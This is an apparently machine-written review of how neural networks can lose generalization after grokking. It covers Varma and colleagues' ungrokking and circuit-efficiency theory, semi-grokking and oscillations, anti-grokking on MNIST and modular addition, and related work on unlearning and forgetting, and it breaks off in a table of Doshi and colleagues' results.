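# Loss of generalization after grokking, and the long-run stability of generalizing solutions

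## Grokking and the ways a network can lose it

Grokking is a rise in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has learned to answer its training examples almost perfectly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it, in small networks learning tables of arithmetic. In the best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of all the problems. It fitted that half in under 1,000 training steps, performed very poorly on the other half until about step 100,000, and approached perfect accuracy there only near step 1,000,000.

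Researchers have since focused mostly on why the gain in generalization comes so late, and much less on whether it lasts. They have still described several ways a network can lose it, under names that are easy to confuse.

A few terms first. Training accuracy is the share of training examples that a network answers correctly, and test accuracy is the same share among examples held back from training. The loss is the number that training tries to lower. It usually measures how little probability the network gives to the right answers, so it can go on falling after accuracy has reached 100%, as the network grows more confident. Gradient descent lowers the loss by working out, for every weight in the network, which direction of change would help, and then taking a small step that way. Most of the experiments below use a variant called AdamW, which keeps running averages of past steps (the optimizer's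 state) and uses them to scale the next one. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero as training goes on. In its simplest form it adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = training loss + wd × ½‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights together and wd sets the strength of the pull.

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training examples. Generalizing solutions also answer unseen examples correctly, while memorizing solutions fail on them. Once training accuracy is near 100%, weaker forces such as weight decay can still move the network from one kind of solution to the other, with no visible change in training accuracy.

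### The two test beds

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks, the first of which is modular addition. The network takes two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 113, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, set up the version that others have copied. They trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs and tested on the rest. Their network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units, a very small version of the kind of network used in language models. They trained it using AdamW with a weight decay of 1 for 40,000 steps, using every training pair at each step. The network fitted its training pairs early, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% at around step 10,000. Grokking did not occur in this set-up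 without some form of regularization, though the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay.

The second task is recognizing handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. Networks normally learn MNIST without a delay between memorizing the training set and generalizing. To produce one, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made two unusual choices. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000, and they multiplied all the initial weights of a three-layer, 200-unit-wide network by a constant greater than 1. In their explanation, generalizing solutions cluster where the overall size of the weights is near some value w_c, while memorizing solutions are plentiful at any larger size. A network that starts with weights that are too large reaches a nearby memorizing solution, and would stay there if weight decay didn't keep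 shrinking the weights. If the weights start at size w₀ and shrink exponentially at rate wd, they reach w_c after a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/wd. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay, and Liu and colleagues found roughly this on MNIST for values of wd between 0.1 and 1. At very low weight decay, their networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts, so something besides weight decay must also affect the delay.

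Random guessing gets 1 answer in 113 right on modular addition, about 0.9%, and 1 in 10 on MNIST. Authors use the word "chance" loosely, however. Prakash and Martin (2026) write in the abstract of *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* that test accuracy falls back to chance late in training, but they report accuracies of about 0.5 on MNIST, which is five times chance, and 0.68 on modular addition, which is more than seventy times chance.

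*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) describes a test accuracy of 19.9% as "near chance" for addition modulo 97, where guessing would give about 1%. The 19.9% probably reflects memorization. The network first sums its internal codes for the two inputs, so it gives the same output for a + b and b + a. If it has only memorized the 20% of pairs in its training set, it also gets the reversed pairs right, which would put test accuracy at roughly 20%. A memorizing network can therefore score well above chance, so a fall to the accuracy that memorization gives is different from a fall to chance.

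### How a grokked network adds

A network that has grokked modular addition treats addition as rotation around a circle. Numbers modulo 113 wrap round like the hours on a clock, and the network places each number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs through all 113 values. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, and its middle layers combine the values for a and b through the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine, to get the angle of the sum. Each candidate answer c receives the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With one frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998, barely below the maximum, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies. These scores all peak at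 the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies in their main network (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). When they deleted those five, accuracy dropped to chance, and when they deleted the others, performance slightly improved.

The details vary between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that such transformers usually use three to eight frequencies, and notes that other training settings can lead to a different mechanism. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes the computation as rotation on a circle, and traces how a two-layer fully connected network learns it.

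Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases: the network memorizes, then the rotation mechanism forms, and then weight decay removes the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumps only in the last phase. For a long stretch before that, both solutions are present in the same weights, and test accuracy mostly reflects which of them dominates the output. A later fall in test accuracy could therefore mean either that the rotation mechanism has decayed or that it is intact but something else now dominates the output. An accuracy curve alone does not distinguish the two.

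### Forms of loss

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, named two of these forms. Ungrokking happens when a grokked network trains further on a much smaller part of its data. Below a certain dataset size, memorizing takes smaller weights than the general rule does, so test accuracy falls. In semi-grokking, test accuracy rises late, as in grokking, but stops partway (at 83% in their example), so it is not strictly a loss.

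Oscillation refers to swings in a network's performance during training. Varma and colleagues credit Thilak and colleagues with describing "slingshots", spikes in the loss that adaptive optimizers in the Adam family can produce. They also credit Notsawo and colleagues with describing a similar phenomenon under the name "oscillations".

The last two forms, anti-grokking and misgrokking, look the same on a plot. Prakash and Martin use "anti-grokking" for a fall in test accuracy on the original dataset after as many as ten million steps, while training accuracy stays perfect. In theoretical work, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues use "misgrokking" for a sudden late drop in test accuracy in models whose early solution generalizes and whose late solution does not. Anti-grokking describes only the observed drop, whereas the definition of misgrokking also includes the cause.

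| Form | What changes | Training accuracy | Who named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrokking | The data: the training set shrinks below a critical size | Near perfect on the smaller set | Varma and colleagues |
| Semi-grokking | Training time, on a dataset close to the critical size | Near perfect | Varma and colleagues |
| Oscillation | The optimizer's state; the data stay the same | Can dip when the loss spikes, then recovers | Thilak and colleagues ("slingshots"); Notsawo and colleagues ("oscillations") |
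| Anti-grokking | Training time only | Stays perfect | Prakash and Martin |
| Misgrokking | Training time only | Stays near perfect | Lyu and colleagues |

Ordinary overfitting differs from a loss of generalization after grokking because no delayed gain comes before it. Test error rises as the network fits the quirks of its training set. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the textbook version as a U-shaped curve of test error against model capacity. The same rise can appear over training time, which is why practitioners often stop training early. It can also appear during a grokking run. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the loss on unseen problems rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell again, so a run stopped at step 50,000 would have looked like ordinary overfitting.

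Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a network to overwrite what it learned from old examples when it trains on new ones. Varma and colleagues treat ungrokking as a special case in which removing some of the old examples is enough, without adding new ones. Prakash and Martin also use the term for the late loss of generalization they report on modular addition. That stretches the term, since the training data in their experiment never change.

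### Why most runs cannot settle the matter

Researchers can see a network lose its solution on unchanged data only if they keep training after the accuracy curve looks finished, and they seldom have a reason to. Power and colleagues capped their division run at a million steps, and test accuracy came near its maximum only close to the end. Nanda and colleagues went on for about four times as long as grokking took. In Prakash and Martin's MNIST experiment, test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and declined over the next nine million. Either of the earlier runs could also have declined later, but training stopped too early to tell.

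Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained fully connected networks on modular addition and division in 384 configurations, of which 356 ran to completion and 297 grokked. Some grokked in under 1,000 steps, which left more than 149,000 steps before the training limit of 150,000. Kataria scored each run by the first step at which test accuracy passed 95%, so a network whose accuracy later fell below that threshold would still count as a success.

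Manir and Rupa trained for longer, 400,000 to 800,000 steps, and one of their runs is an exception to the complaint that experiments stop too soon. Their main network passed 99% test accuracy at step 33,000 and was still at about 99.35% at step 400,000, twelve times as far into training. In proportion, they followed it for longer than Prakash and Martin followed their MNIST network after its peak, and it still generalized. This is only one random seed, though, and another seed with the same settings didn't grok until step 212,000, so its run covered less than twice that time. Manir and Rupa also summarize their runs by the first crossing of a threshold.

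A second gap, which longer runs alone would not close, is whether generalization remains stable without weight decay. Manir and Rupa's main run used weight decay, as did every configuration in Kataria's sweep, where the lowest setting was wd = 0.1. Stable curves from such runs are good evidence about training with weight decay but limited evidence about training without it. Prakash and Martin saw their large fall on MNIST without weight decay, and only a slight fall with a small amount of it.

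### Is grokking an artefact of contrived settings?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking is an edge case with little bearing on practice. They point out that it appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed so far, and on other kinds of data researchers have had to inflate the initial weights to produce it. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that grokking looks dramatic partly because researchers plot accuracy, and that the loss curves are less striking.

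The results from the MNIST test bed mostly support them. Liu and colleagues call the enlarged weights "a bit artificial", and they saw no grokking on MNIST with standard initial weights. They did get delayed generalization on film reviews and on the properties of molecules, but only with initial weights six times the usual size for the reviews and three times for the molecules. The jump on film reviews was also less sharp than on arithmetic.

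Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) offer evidence on the other side in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*. They found grokking in Gaussian processes and linear regression, which are much simpler statistical models. They suggest that it may be possible in any model whose search for a solution weighs error against complexity, which would mean it isn't specific to transformers. But a general effect may still appear only under special conditions. Miller and colleagues also induced grokking by adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs, which Jeffares and van der Schaar use as one of their examples of such conditions.

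The objection has less force against the question of stability than against grokking itself, because the question of whether long training degrades a good solution applies to any network, including one that generalized immediately. Jeffares and van der Schaar also accept that such edge cases are useful for testing broad theories of how networks learn, but they reject drawing direct conclusions about practice from them. A collapse in a network whose initial weights were eight times their normal size, trained on a thousand images, can't be used to estimate how often ordinarily trained networks would collapse.

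## Ungrokking: loss of generalization when the training data change

Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking from their theory of why networks grok, and only then looked for it in experiments.

### Why fewer examples should undo grokking

The theory concerns circuits, meaning any mechanisms inside a network that turn an input into logits, which are scores for the possible answers. Varma and colleagues assume that the network contains two kinds of circuit, one that stores memorized answers and one that computes the general rule. The network adds up their logits and gives the answer with the highest total.

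Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the training loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor. Larger logits normally need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles where the two effects balance. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. A more efficient circuit produces more confidence for the same penalty, so it should end up stronger than a less efficient one that fits the same examples.

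A circuit that computes a + b modulo 113 already gives the right answer for any pair added to the training set, so its efficiency should stay the same as the set grows. A memorizing circuit's efficiency should fall, because it has to store nearly every new pair separately, and each one takes extra weight.

With only a handful of examples, memorizing them almost certainly takes a smaller weight norm than computing a general rule. The norm needed to memorize grows with each example, while the norm needed for the rule stays the same, so the two should be equal at some dataset size, D_crit. Weight decay strengthens the rule above D_crit and the memorized answers below it. A task with few possible inputs might have no D_crit, because memorizing even the complete set of examples could take a smaller norm than the rule.

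Suppose a network groks on a dataset much larger than D_crit and then continues training on a subset much smaller than D_crit. It still answers every remaining example correctly, but its weights are larger than they need to be to fit the smaller dataset. Gradient descent can lower the total loss by weakening the rule and strengthening memorized answers to the remaining examples, which lowers test accuracy.

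Nanda and colleagues had already speculated that grokking occurs when there is just enough data for training to favor generalizing over memorizing, and Liu and colleagues had described a critical training-set size below which generalization is impossible. Neither idea directly implies that a network that already generalizes would stop if its training set shrank, because a network might need much less data to keep a rule than to find it. Varma and colleagues' theory rules this out if weight decay is active and training continues for long enough, because D_crit depends on which solution is more efficient, not on which one the network found first.

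### A worked example

A toy model from the same paper makes the competition concrete. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from a trained network. Let w_G and w_M be the strengths of the generalizing and memorizing circuits, and let P_G and P_M be the size of the weights that each needs for one unit of output. In the simplest version, the weight-decay cost is

cost = P_G² w_G² + P_M² w_M²

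Both circuits fit the training examples equally well, so the training loss depends only on the total output, w_G + w_M. Hold that total at 1 and move a small amount of output δ from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. The change adds about 2P_G² w_G δ to the cost and saves about 2P_M² w_M δ. At the cheapest split these amounts are equal, which gives

w_G / w_M = P_M² / P_G²

If P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, the ratio is 4 to 1, and the generalizing circuit supplies 80% of the output. Now suppose that removing examples lets the network memorize the rest with much smaller weights, which cuts P_M to 0.5. The ratio becomes 1 to 4, and the best split gives the generalizing circuit only 20% of the output. Keeping the old 80/20 split would incur a weight decay penalty of 0.65, compared with 0.20 for the new one. Weight decay therefore moves the network away from the generalizing circuit, even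 though both splits fit the training data equally well.

On an unseen example, the generalizing circuit adds w_G to the score of the right answer and the memorizing circuit adds w_M to the score of a wrong one. The network answers correctly when w_G is larger. A gradual change in the split between w_G and w_M can therefore produce an abrupt change in accuracy at the point where the two circuits are equally efficient.

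How evenly the circuits share the output also depends on κ, a number in the model that describes how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. The example above uses κ = 1, while Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2 in their simulation. Higher values of κ give a larger share to the circuit that needs smaller weights for the same output.

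| κ | Generalizing circuit's share when P_M = 2 | Its share when P_M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 89% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 0% |

The table shows the most efficient split in each case, but training may not always reach it. When κ is above 2, a network with only the less efficient circuit can also be stable against small disturbances.

### How ungrokking should differ from ordinary forgetting

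Catastrophic forgetting is common, so a fall in test accuracy after the training data change isn't surprising in itself. Varma and colleagues made three predictions that were more specific.

Accuracy should stay high for remaining datasets down to about D_crit in size and drop sharply below that. Removing examples should also be enough to cause the drop, even if no new ones replace them.

The last prediction is that the strength of weight decay should have no effect on the final test accuracy. In the toy model, wd multiplies the penalties on both circuits, so doubling it doesn't change which split has the lowest total penalty. Stronger weight decay may bring the network to that split sooner, but it shouldn't reduce the final test accuracy further. This prediction is useful because it contradicts the natural guess that weight decay causes ungrokking by wearing the old solution away, in which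 case stronger weight decay should do more damage.

### The experiments

Varma and colleagues first checked the claim about efficiency in a modular-addition set-up close to that of Nanda and colleagues. They trained some networks on random answers, so that the networks could only memorize. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that only generalize, and confirmed that the rotation mechanism produced more than 95% of the size of these networks' logits. They then compared how large the weights had to be in each kind of network to produce a given logit.

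As predicted, memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and generalizing networks did not. But the results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that part of the variation comes from the frequencies a network uses for its rotations, since some sets of frequencies may be more efficient than others. Random answers may also make memorization look less efficient than it is in real addition, because a network that memorizes true sums can store one answer for both a + b and b + a, which random answers don't allow.

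In the main experiment, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until accuracy reached 100%, then continued training on a small random subset. They varied the subset size and the strength of weight decay. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, or about 3% to 12% of the full table, with ten seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Test accuracy fell to a poor level with the smallest subsets and to middling values with intermediate ones, including about 0.7 at 800 to 1,000 pairs.

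The prediction about removing examples clearly held, since these networks saw no new pairs or answers in the second stage. However, they had trained on every pair in the first stage, including the "test" pairs, so their initial score of 100% was not evidence of generalization. Varma and colleagues describe the starting networks as containing only the generalizing circuit, which is better evidence. Any leftover memory of the test pairs should also have helped the networks keep their accuracy, so the earlier training on those pairs doesn't explain the fall. Still, a network that had grokked on 30% of the pairs would have been a cleaner starting point.

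The evidence for a sharp threshold is a little weaker. Varma and colleagues plotted final accuracy against subset size and reported a sharp transition from strong to near-zero accuracy, but in their appendix they describe the same relationship as smooth. Both descriptions can be right if accuracy changes continuously over a fairly narrow range of sizes, as the intermediate scores suggest. The threshold is therefore better described as a range of subset sizes than as a single number of examples.

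The prediction about weight decay held best on modular addition, where the curves for different strengths nearly coincided. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and the algebra of permutations, training for 100,000 steps on each reduced dataset. Accuracy fell below 100% in many cases and often came close to zero. On most of these tasks, the transition came at the same dataset size regardless of weight decay. The fixed number of steps may explain some of the exceptions, because a network with weak weight decay takes longer to converge.

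### How fixed the threshold is

In these experiments, D_crit differed between networks that started from random weights and networks that started from a grokked solution. It should be the same for both if it depends only on how efficient the two solutions are. Grokked networks settled at a test accuracy of about 0.7 with 800 to 1,000 examples, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach a similar level. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

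Part of the gap may come from unfinished training. Varma and colleagues think many of their runs from random weights would have generalized further if they had continued. They also found that, on the small datasets, networks starting from the grokked solution reached a lower training loss than networks starting from random weights, which had missed the better solutions or hadn't reached them yet. So in practice a network can keep a rule with less data than it needs to find one, and an estimate of D_crit from ordinary grokking runs may be too high for predicting when a grokked network will fail.

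D_crit depends on the size of the network as well as the task. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) extended the same modular-addition set-up to transformers with different hidden sizes and found that larger ones reached near-perfect accuracy on held-out pairs with less data. A subset that makes a small network ungrok might therefore leave a larger one unaffected, although these experiments measured how much data networks need to start generalizing, not how much they need to keep generalizing.

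*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also concerns the data needed to generalize in the first place. It reports that, on one task, language models memorized their training examples within 500 steps at every dataset size, but test accuracy stayed below 50% with 1,000 or 1,500 examples. At the critical size, test accuracy reached 100% after about 3,500 steps. This supports the existence of a threshold outside modular addition, but it doesn't show that a model would lose its accuracy if the dataset later shrank. The evidence for ungrokking still comes mainly from Varma and colleagues' runs.

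*Why Do You Grok?* describes a rival explanation of why dataset size matters, which it attributes to Kumar and colleagues. They hypothesize that a network groks when it moves from a "kernel" regime, in which its internal features barely change, to a "rich" regime, in which it learns new ones. This requires a dataset large enough that generalization is possible but small enough that it isn't easy. The hypothesis explains why networks grok only at certain dataset sizes, but it doesn't by itself imply that a network that has learned good features will lose them when examples are removed from the training data. Ungrokking is better evidence for circuit efficiency than ordinary grokking is, because fewer of the competing theories predict it.

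### What happens without weight decay

The theory's biggest limitation, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it depends on weight decay. If wd = 0 in the toy model, the weight penalty disappears and every split between the two circuits is equally good. The model then doesn't explain why a network would grok, or why a grokked network would ungrok when its dataset shrinks.

Yet some networks grok without weight decay. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained two-layer fully connected networks with ordinary gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no regularization, and they still generalized suddenly. Squared error also removes the pressure for ever larger logits, because an output that overshoots its fixed target increases the loss. Neither of the two opposing pressures that Varma and colleagues describe was therefore present in its usual form.

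Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favours solutions with small weights, adding to the effect of weight decay. That could explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker but sometimes still happens without it. It could also cause ungrokking without weight decay, but only if this preference favours memorization on small datasets, as weight decay does. A direct test would be to continue training a grokked network on a few hundred pairs with weight decay switched off. If test accuracy fell, that would suggest something other than weight decay favours solutions with small weights. If accuracy stayed high, weight decay would look necessary for ungrokking, even though it isn't necessary for grokking.

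Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, also question the role of weight decay. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 117 and periodically rescaled its weights to keep their overall size roughly constant. It generalized quickly and consistently across seeds, whereas networks without this rescaling did so only with strong weight decay. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the important quantity is the effective learning rate, the size of a training step relative to the size of the weights. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by shrinking the weights, so that each step changes them proportionally more.

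This result is a problem for any claim that the weights must shrink before a network can generalize, but less of a problem for circuit efficiency. A network whose weights must keep a constant size still has a limited amount of weight, and it lowers its loss most by putting that weight into the more efficient circuit. In the toy model, getting the most output from a fixed amount of weight gives the same 4-to-1 split as getting a fixed output with the least weight. Both effects could be present, with the effective learning rate determining how fast a network moves between solutions and efficiency determining which one it ends up with.

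Results on another task suggest that relative weight size does matter for grokking. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes that grokking occurs only when memorizing takes larger weights than generalizing, and that a bigger gap means a longer delay. All 20 of its runs on modular multiplication grokked. With p = 97, the memorizing weights were much larger than for addition, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of a few chosen bits are switched on, the weights were smaller at memorization than at the end of training, and the networks learned the rule without a grokking phase. Weight decay can't have drawn them to the rule, since their weights grew. The argument for ungrokking assumes that the rule takes smaller weights than memorizing, so it wouldn't apply to a task like this.

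### When the removed examples are not random

D_crit is a number of examples, which is a reasonable measure if the remaining examples are a random sample. A non-random selection can change what the network needs to learn. Suppose we keep only the 113 pairs in which b = 0. The answer is then always a, so a network could fit every example by copying its first input. Copying differs from both memorization and modular addition, and it may be more efficient than either. The theory could still explain why the network drifts towards copying, but only if it included copying as a third circuit.

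Another selection would damage a grokked network while leaving the dataset far above D_crit. Suppose a researcher removes every pair containing the number 57, which is only 225 of the 12,769 pairs. The network stores separate input weights for each number, and those for 57 no longer affect the loss on any training example. Weight decay still shrinks them, and without it they would not change. With the learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1 that Varma and colleagues used, they would lose about 63% of their size every 1,000 steps. The network should eventually fail on sums involving 57 but still add the other numbers correctly. This prediction is inferred from the training rule, not from a reported experiment. The mechanism also differs from ungrokking, because memorized answers do not replace the general solution.

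Some experimental evidence suggests that coverage matters separately from quantity. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied a transformer with about 12,000 parameters on a task composed of several subtasks. A single model failed to grok the whole task, but a chain of specialist models succeeded with the same amount of data, because each was trained on most of the possible inputs to its own subtask. The single model still failed in all ten runs when it was given the same intermediate steps to learn from. However, the specialists succeeded by memorizing their subtasks, so this result shows the effect of how densely the examples cover a task and doesn't address whether a general rule survives.

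Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, changed the make-up of a training set while keeping its size fixed. They trained language models with 11.5 million parameters and tested whether the models matched pronouns to names, using "she" after a girl's name, as in "Sue cried because". In text from the web, "he" is much more common than "she", so this rule competes with a general preference for "he". One model followed the rule on 94% of held-out items by step 925 and on almost none by step 3,500, although the training text still included examples of it. The model still chose correctly after boys' names, where the rule and the general preference agree. Models trained on a collection of simple children's stories, which had many more examples of the rule, kept following it in all nine runs.

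The two collections differ in many ways, so Li and Sreedhar also trained new models on edited versions of the stories. They tested a second rule, the use of "an" before a vowel, by changing "an" to "a" in a chosen share of cases. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the original text, which had 23 correct uses for every incorrect one. It fell to 0.67 when correct and incorrect uses were nearly equal in number, to 0.29 when there was about one correct use for every three incorrect ones, and to zero when they changed every case. The edits didn't change the number of words, so the loss came entirely from the ratio of correct to incorrect uses.

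This is related to ungrokking, but less closely than the name "natural ungrokking" suggests. The models learned these rules early, without the delay that defines grokking. A broad preference for a common word, rather than a set of memorized examples, replaced the pronoun rule. The edits also added wrong examples to the text, whereas Varma and colleagues only removed correct ones. Both sets of results fit the idea that a competing solution can displace a rule while the network continues to fit its training data. Both also depend on model size. Li and Sreedhar found that the pronoun rule collapsed in small public language models but not in those with 410 million parameters or more.

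Li and Sreedhar found the pronoun rule much harder to rescue than to destroy. They added examples of "she" after girls' names to the web text, up to three times the density at which the rule survives in the children's stories, and saw no valid recovery in any run. Concentrating the extra examples before the usual point of collapse didn't help either. One model kept the rule while the additions continued but lost it afterwards. The extra examples were mixed into new training runs, so the results show how hard it is to prevent a collapse, but not whether a collapsed model can relearn the rule. For ungrokking in the strict sense, the circuit efficiency theory predicts that returning the missing examples should eventually restore the general solution, because memorizing them becomes less efficient again.

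### New data after grokking

In the simplest version of the theory, adding data should be harmless because a general rule already covers the new examples. This holds for modular addition, where the rule determines every answer, but not for factual questions. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that when transformers grok tasks that require combining several stored facts, their ability transfers only to a limited extent to facts they hadn't learned before. The paper argues that grokking on such tasks mostly connects memorized facts to reasoning circuits that already exist. If so, each new fact needs its own storage, so the generalizing solution needs more storage as the amount of data grows, and there may be no single crossing point like D_crit.

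New data can also conflict with the old rule. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) took models with perfect test accuracy and trained them until they had memorized additional data with random labels. Models trained with AdamW fell from 100% to below 75% on the original task, while others, which they call high-entropy models, retained about 95%. Training and test accuracy before the additional training would not predict this difference.

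Random labels have no rule behind them, so the models could learn them only by memorizing. We can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the memorized answers damaged the old rule or only interfered with it on test examples. Zhang and colleagues also examined the weights and found that the high-entropy models had a higher effective rank both before and after the extra training, meaning that their weight matrices made substantial use of more independent directions. They propose that these richer features act as a buffer against forgetting. But the two groups of models came from different training methods, which may differ in other ways that also affect forgetting.

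Lyle and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which a network keeps old features for too long. They trained image classifiers on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and then added the rest. Networks trained this way often perform worse than networks trained on all the data from the start. The gap closed when Lyle and colleagues held the overall size of the weights fixed and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, which allowed the networks to replace their early features. Raising the learning rate also triggered grokking on modular arithmetic, even after several hundred thousand steps at a rate too low for grokking to occur.

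If the large steps that remove poor features can also remove good ones, a network that adapts easily to new data may also lose a general rule more quickly when the data change. Lyle and colleagues recommend raising the learning rate only temporarily, because networks need smaller steps afterwards to settle. In their modular arithmetic runs, the learning rate declined after grokking and test accuracy stayed perfect to a million steps. The dataset never changed, so these runs don't measure how well the solution would have withstood new or missing examples.

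### Deliberate removal of examples

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, for instance when someone asks a company to delete their data. Most unlearning methods actively push the model away from the unwanted examples, which ungrokking does not. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) tested whether unlearning works better before or after grokking. They trained two types of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and saved one copy of each at the best early stopping point and another after a late rise in accuracy, typically around step 500,000. They then used five standard methods to try to remove the influence of 15% to 50% of the images in two of the ten classes.

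The late copies generally forgot more of the chosen images and retained more of everything else. In one case, a method called SCRUB left the early copy with 25.07% accuracy on the images it was supposed to forget and the late copy with 3.70%, and the late copy also did better on test images. This doesn't contradict ungrokking, because removing up to half of two classes takes away at most a tenth of the training set, whereas the networks of Varma and colleagues lost 88% or more of theirs. A generalizing solution should survive such a small reduction if the original dataset was well above D_crit.

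The terms "before" and "after" grokking don't fit this comparison exactly. Before any removal, one of the early copies classified about 79% of the retained training images correctly, while the late copy classified all of them correctly. That early copy hadn't finished fitting its training data, so it wasn't in the pre-grokking phase as the term is used for modular arithmetic. Some of the late copy's advantage may come simply from training five to six times as long. Liang and Li do not recommend training for that long in practice, and they obtained some of the benefits with a different optimizer that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights matter less.

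A very low score on the forgotten images is also not clearly a success. Liang and Li define the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on them. Such a model would have learned the same classes from other examples, so it would still recognize most of those images and should score about as well on them as on test images. An accuracy of 3.70% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the model must be avoiding the right answers. A network that had lost only its memory of those images and kept its general solution would score much higher.

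## Mixed and oscillating states

Ungrokking takes a network from mostly general answers to mostly memorized ones, but a network can also end up with a mixture of the two. In the toy model of circuit efficiency, the generalizing and memorizing circuits are about equally efficient near D_crit. A network there can end up with both circuits if κ is below 2, but with only one if κ is above 2. Varma and colleagues couldn't tell from the theory which outcome to expect in real networks, so they looked for mixtures experimentally.

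### Semi-grokking near the critical size

Mixtures are hard to observe because the time a network takes to grok rises very steeply as the dataset shrinks, and because test accuracy is very sensitive to the balance between the circuits, which varies with the random seed. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks on modular addition, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. These sizes are slightly above their estimate of D_crit, and they hoped chance would produce evenly matched circuits in some runs.

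At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including the one that reached 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps, or paused at several different levels, before they generalized fully. Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training, so semi-grokking may often be temporary.

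Varma and colleagues describe one hand-picked run in detail. The network trained on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the full table. Its test accuracy rose to about 55% at 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Memorization alone can't explain that plateau, because it would give a test accuracy of only about 12%, even counting the reversed pairs. At 18 million steps, the overall size of the weights dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. They speculate that gradient descent had found a version of the general rule that is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

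This run climbed in stages and didn't move back and forth between solutions. Its test loss did rise again at 32 million steps, and Varma and colleagues say they don't know why. Loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, so this isn't necessarily a return to memorization. The 83% run is closer to an oscillation, because its test accuracy spiked several times before settling and its training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. Varma and colleagues don't explain either observation, but they used every training pair at each step, so random sampling of training examples can't be the cause.

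The best evidence that such networks contain both circuits comes from their logits. Varma and colleagues collected a network's score for every possible answer to every pair, about 1.4 million numbers. They measured how much of this output had the form cos(w(a+b−c)), which the rotation mechanism produces, and attributed the rest to memorization. Across networks that had ungrokked on datasets of different sizes, the ratio between the two contributions changed steadily with dataset size and spanned six orders of magnitude.

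Varma and colleagues warn that this measure tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit and underestimate the memorizing one. Both circuits raise the score of the right answer on training pairs, so some of the memorizing circuit's output also fits the cosine pattern, and the method attributes that part to the generalizing circuit. A steady trend across dataset sizes is more reliable than the exact ratio in any single network.

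### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

Accuracy alone can't reveal leftover memorization in a grokked network, because the rule it learned already gives the correct labels for the training examples. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made memorization visible in *To Grok or Not to Grok* by giving some training examples wrong labels. The rule can't produce those labels, so a network that reproduces them must have memorized them.

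Doshi and colleagues' main network had two layers and 500 hidden units, each of which squares its input. They trained it on half of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, with random labels on 35% of them. They used AdamW with a squared-error loss for 2,000 steps and varied the weight decay. They measured training accuracy against the labels used in training, including the wrong ones.

| Weight decay | State | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
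|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Coexistence | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| 5 | Partial inversion | Between 70% and 90% | Close to 100% |
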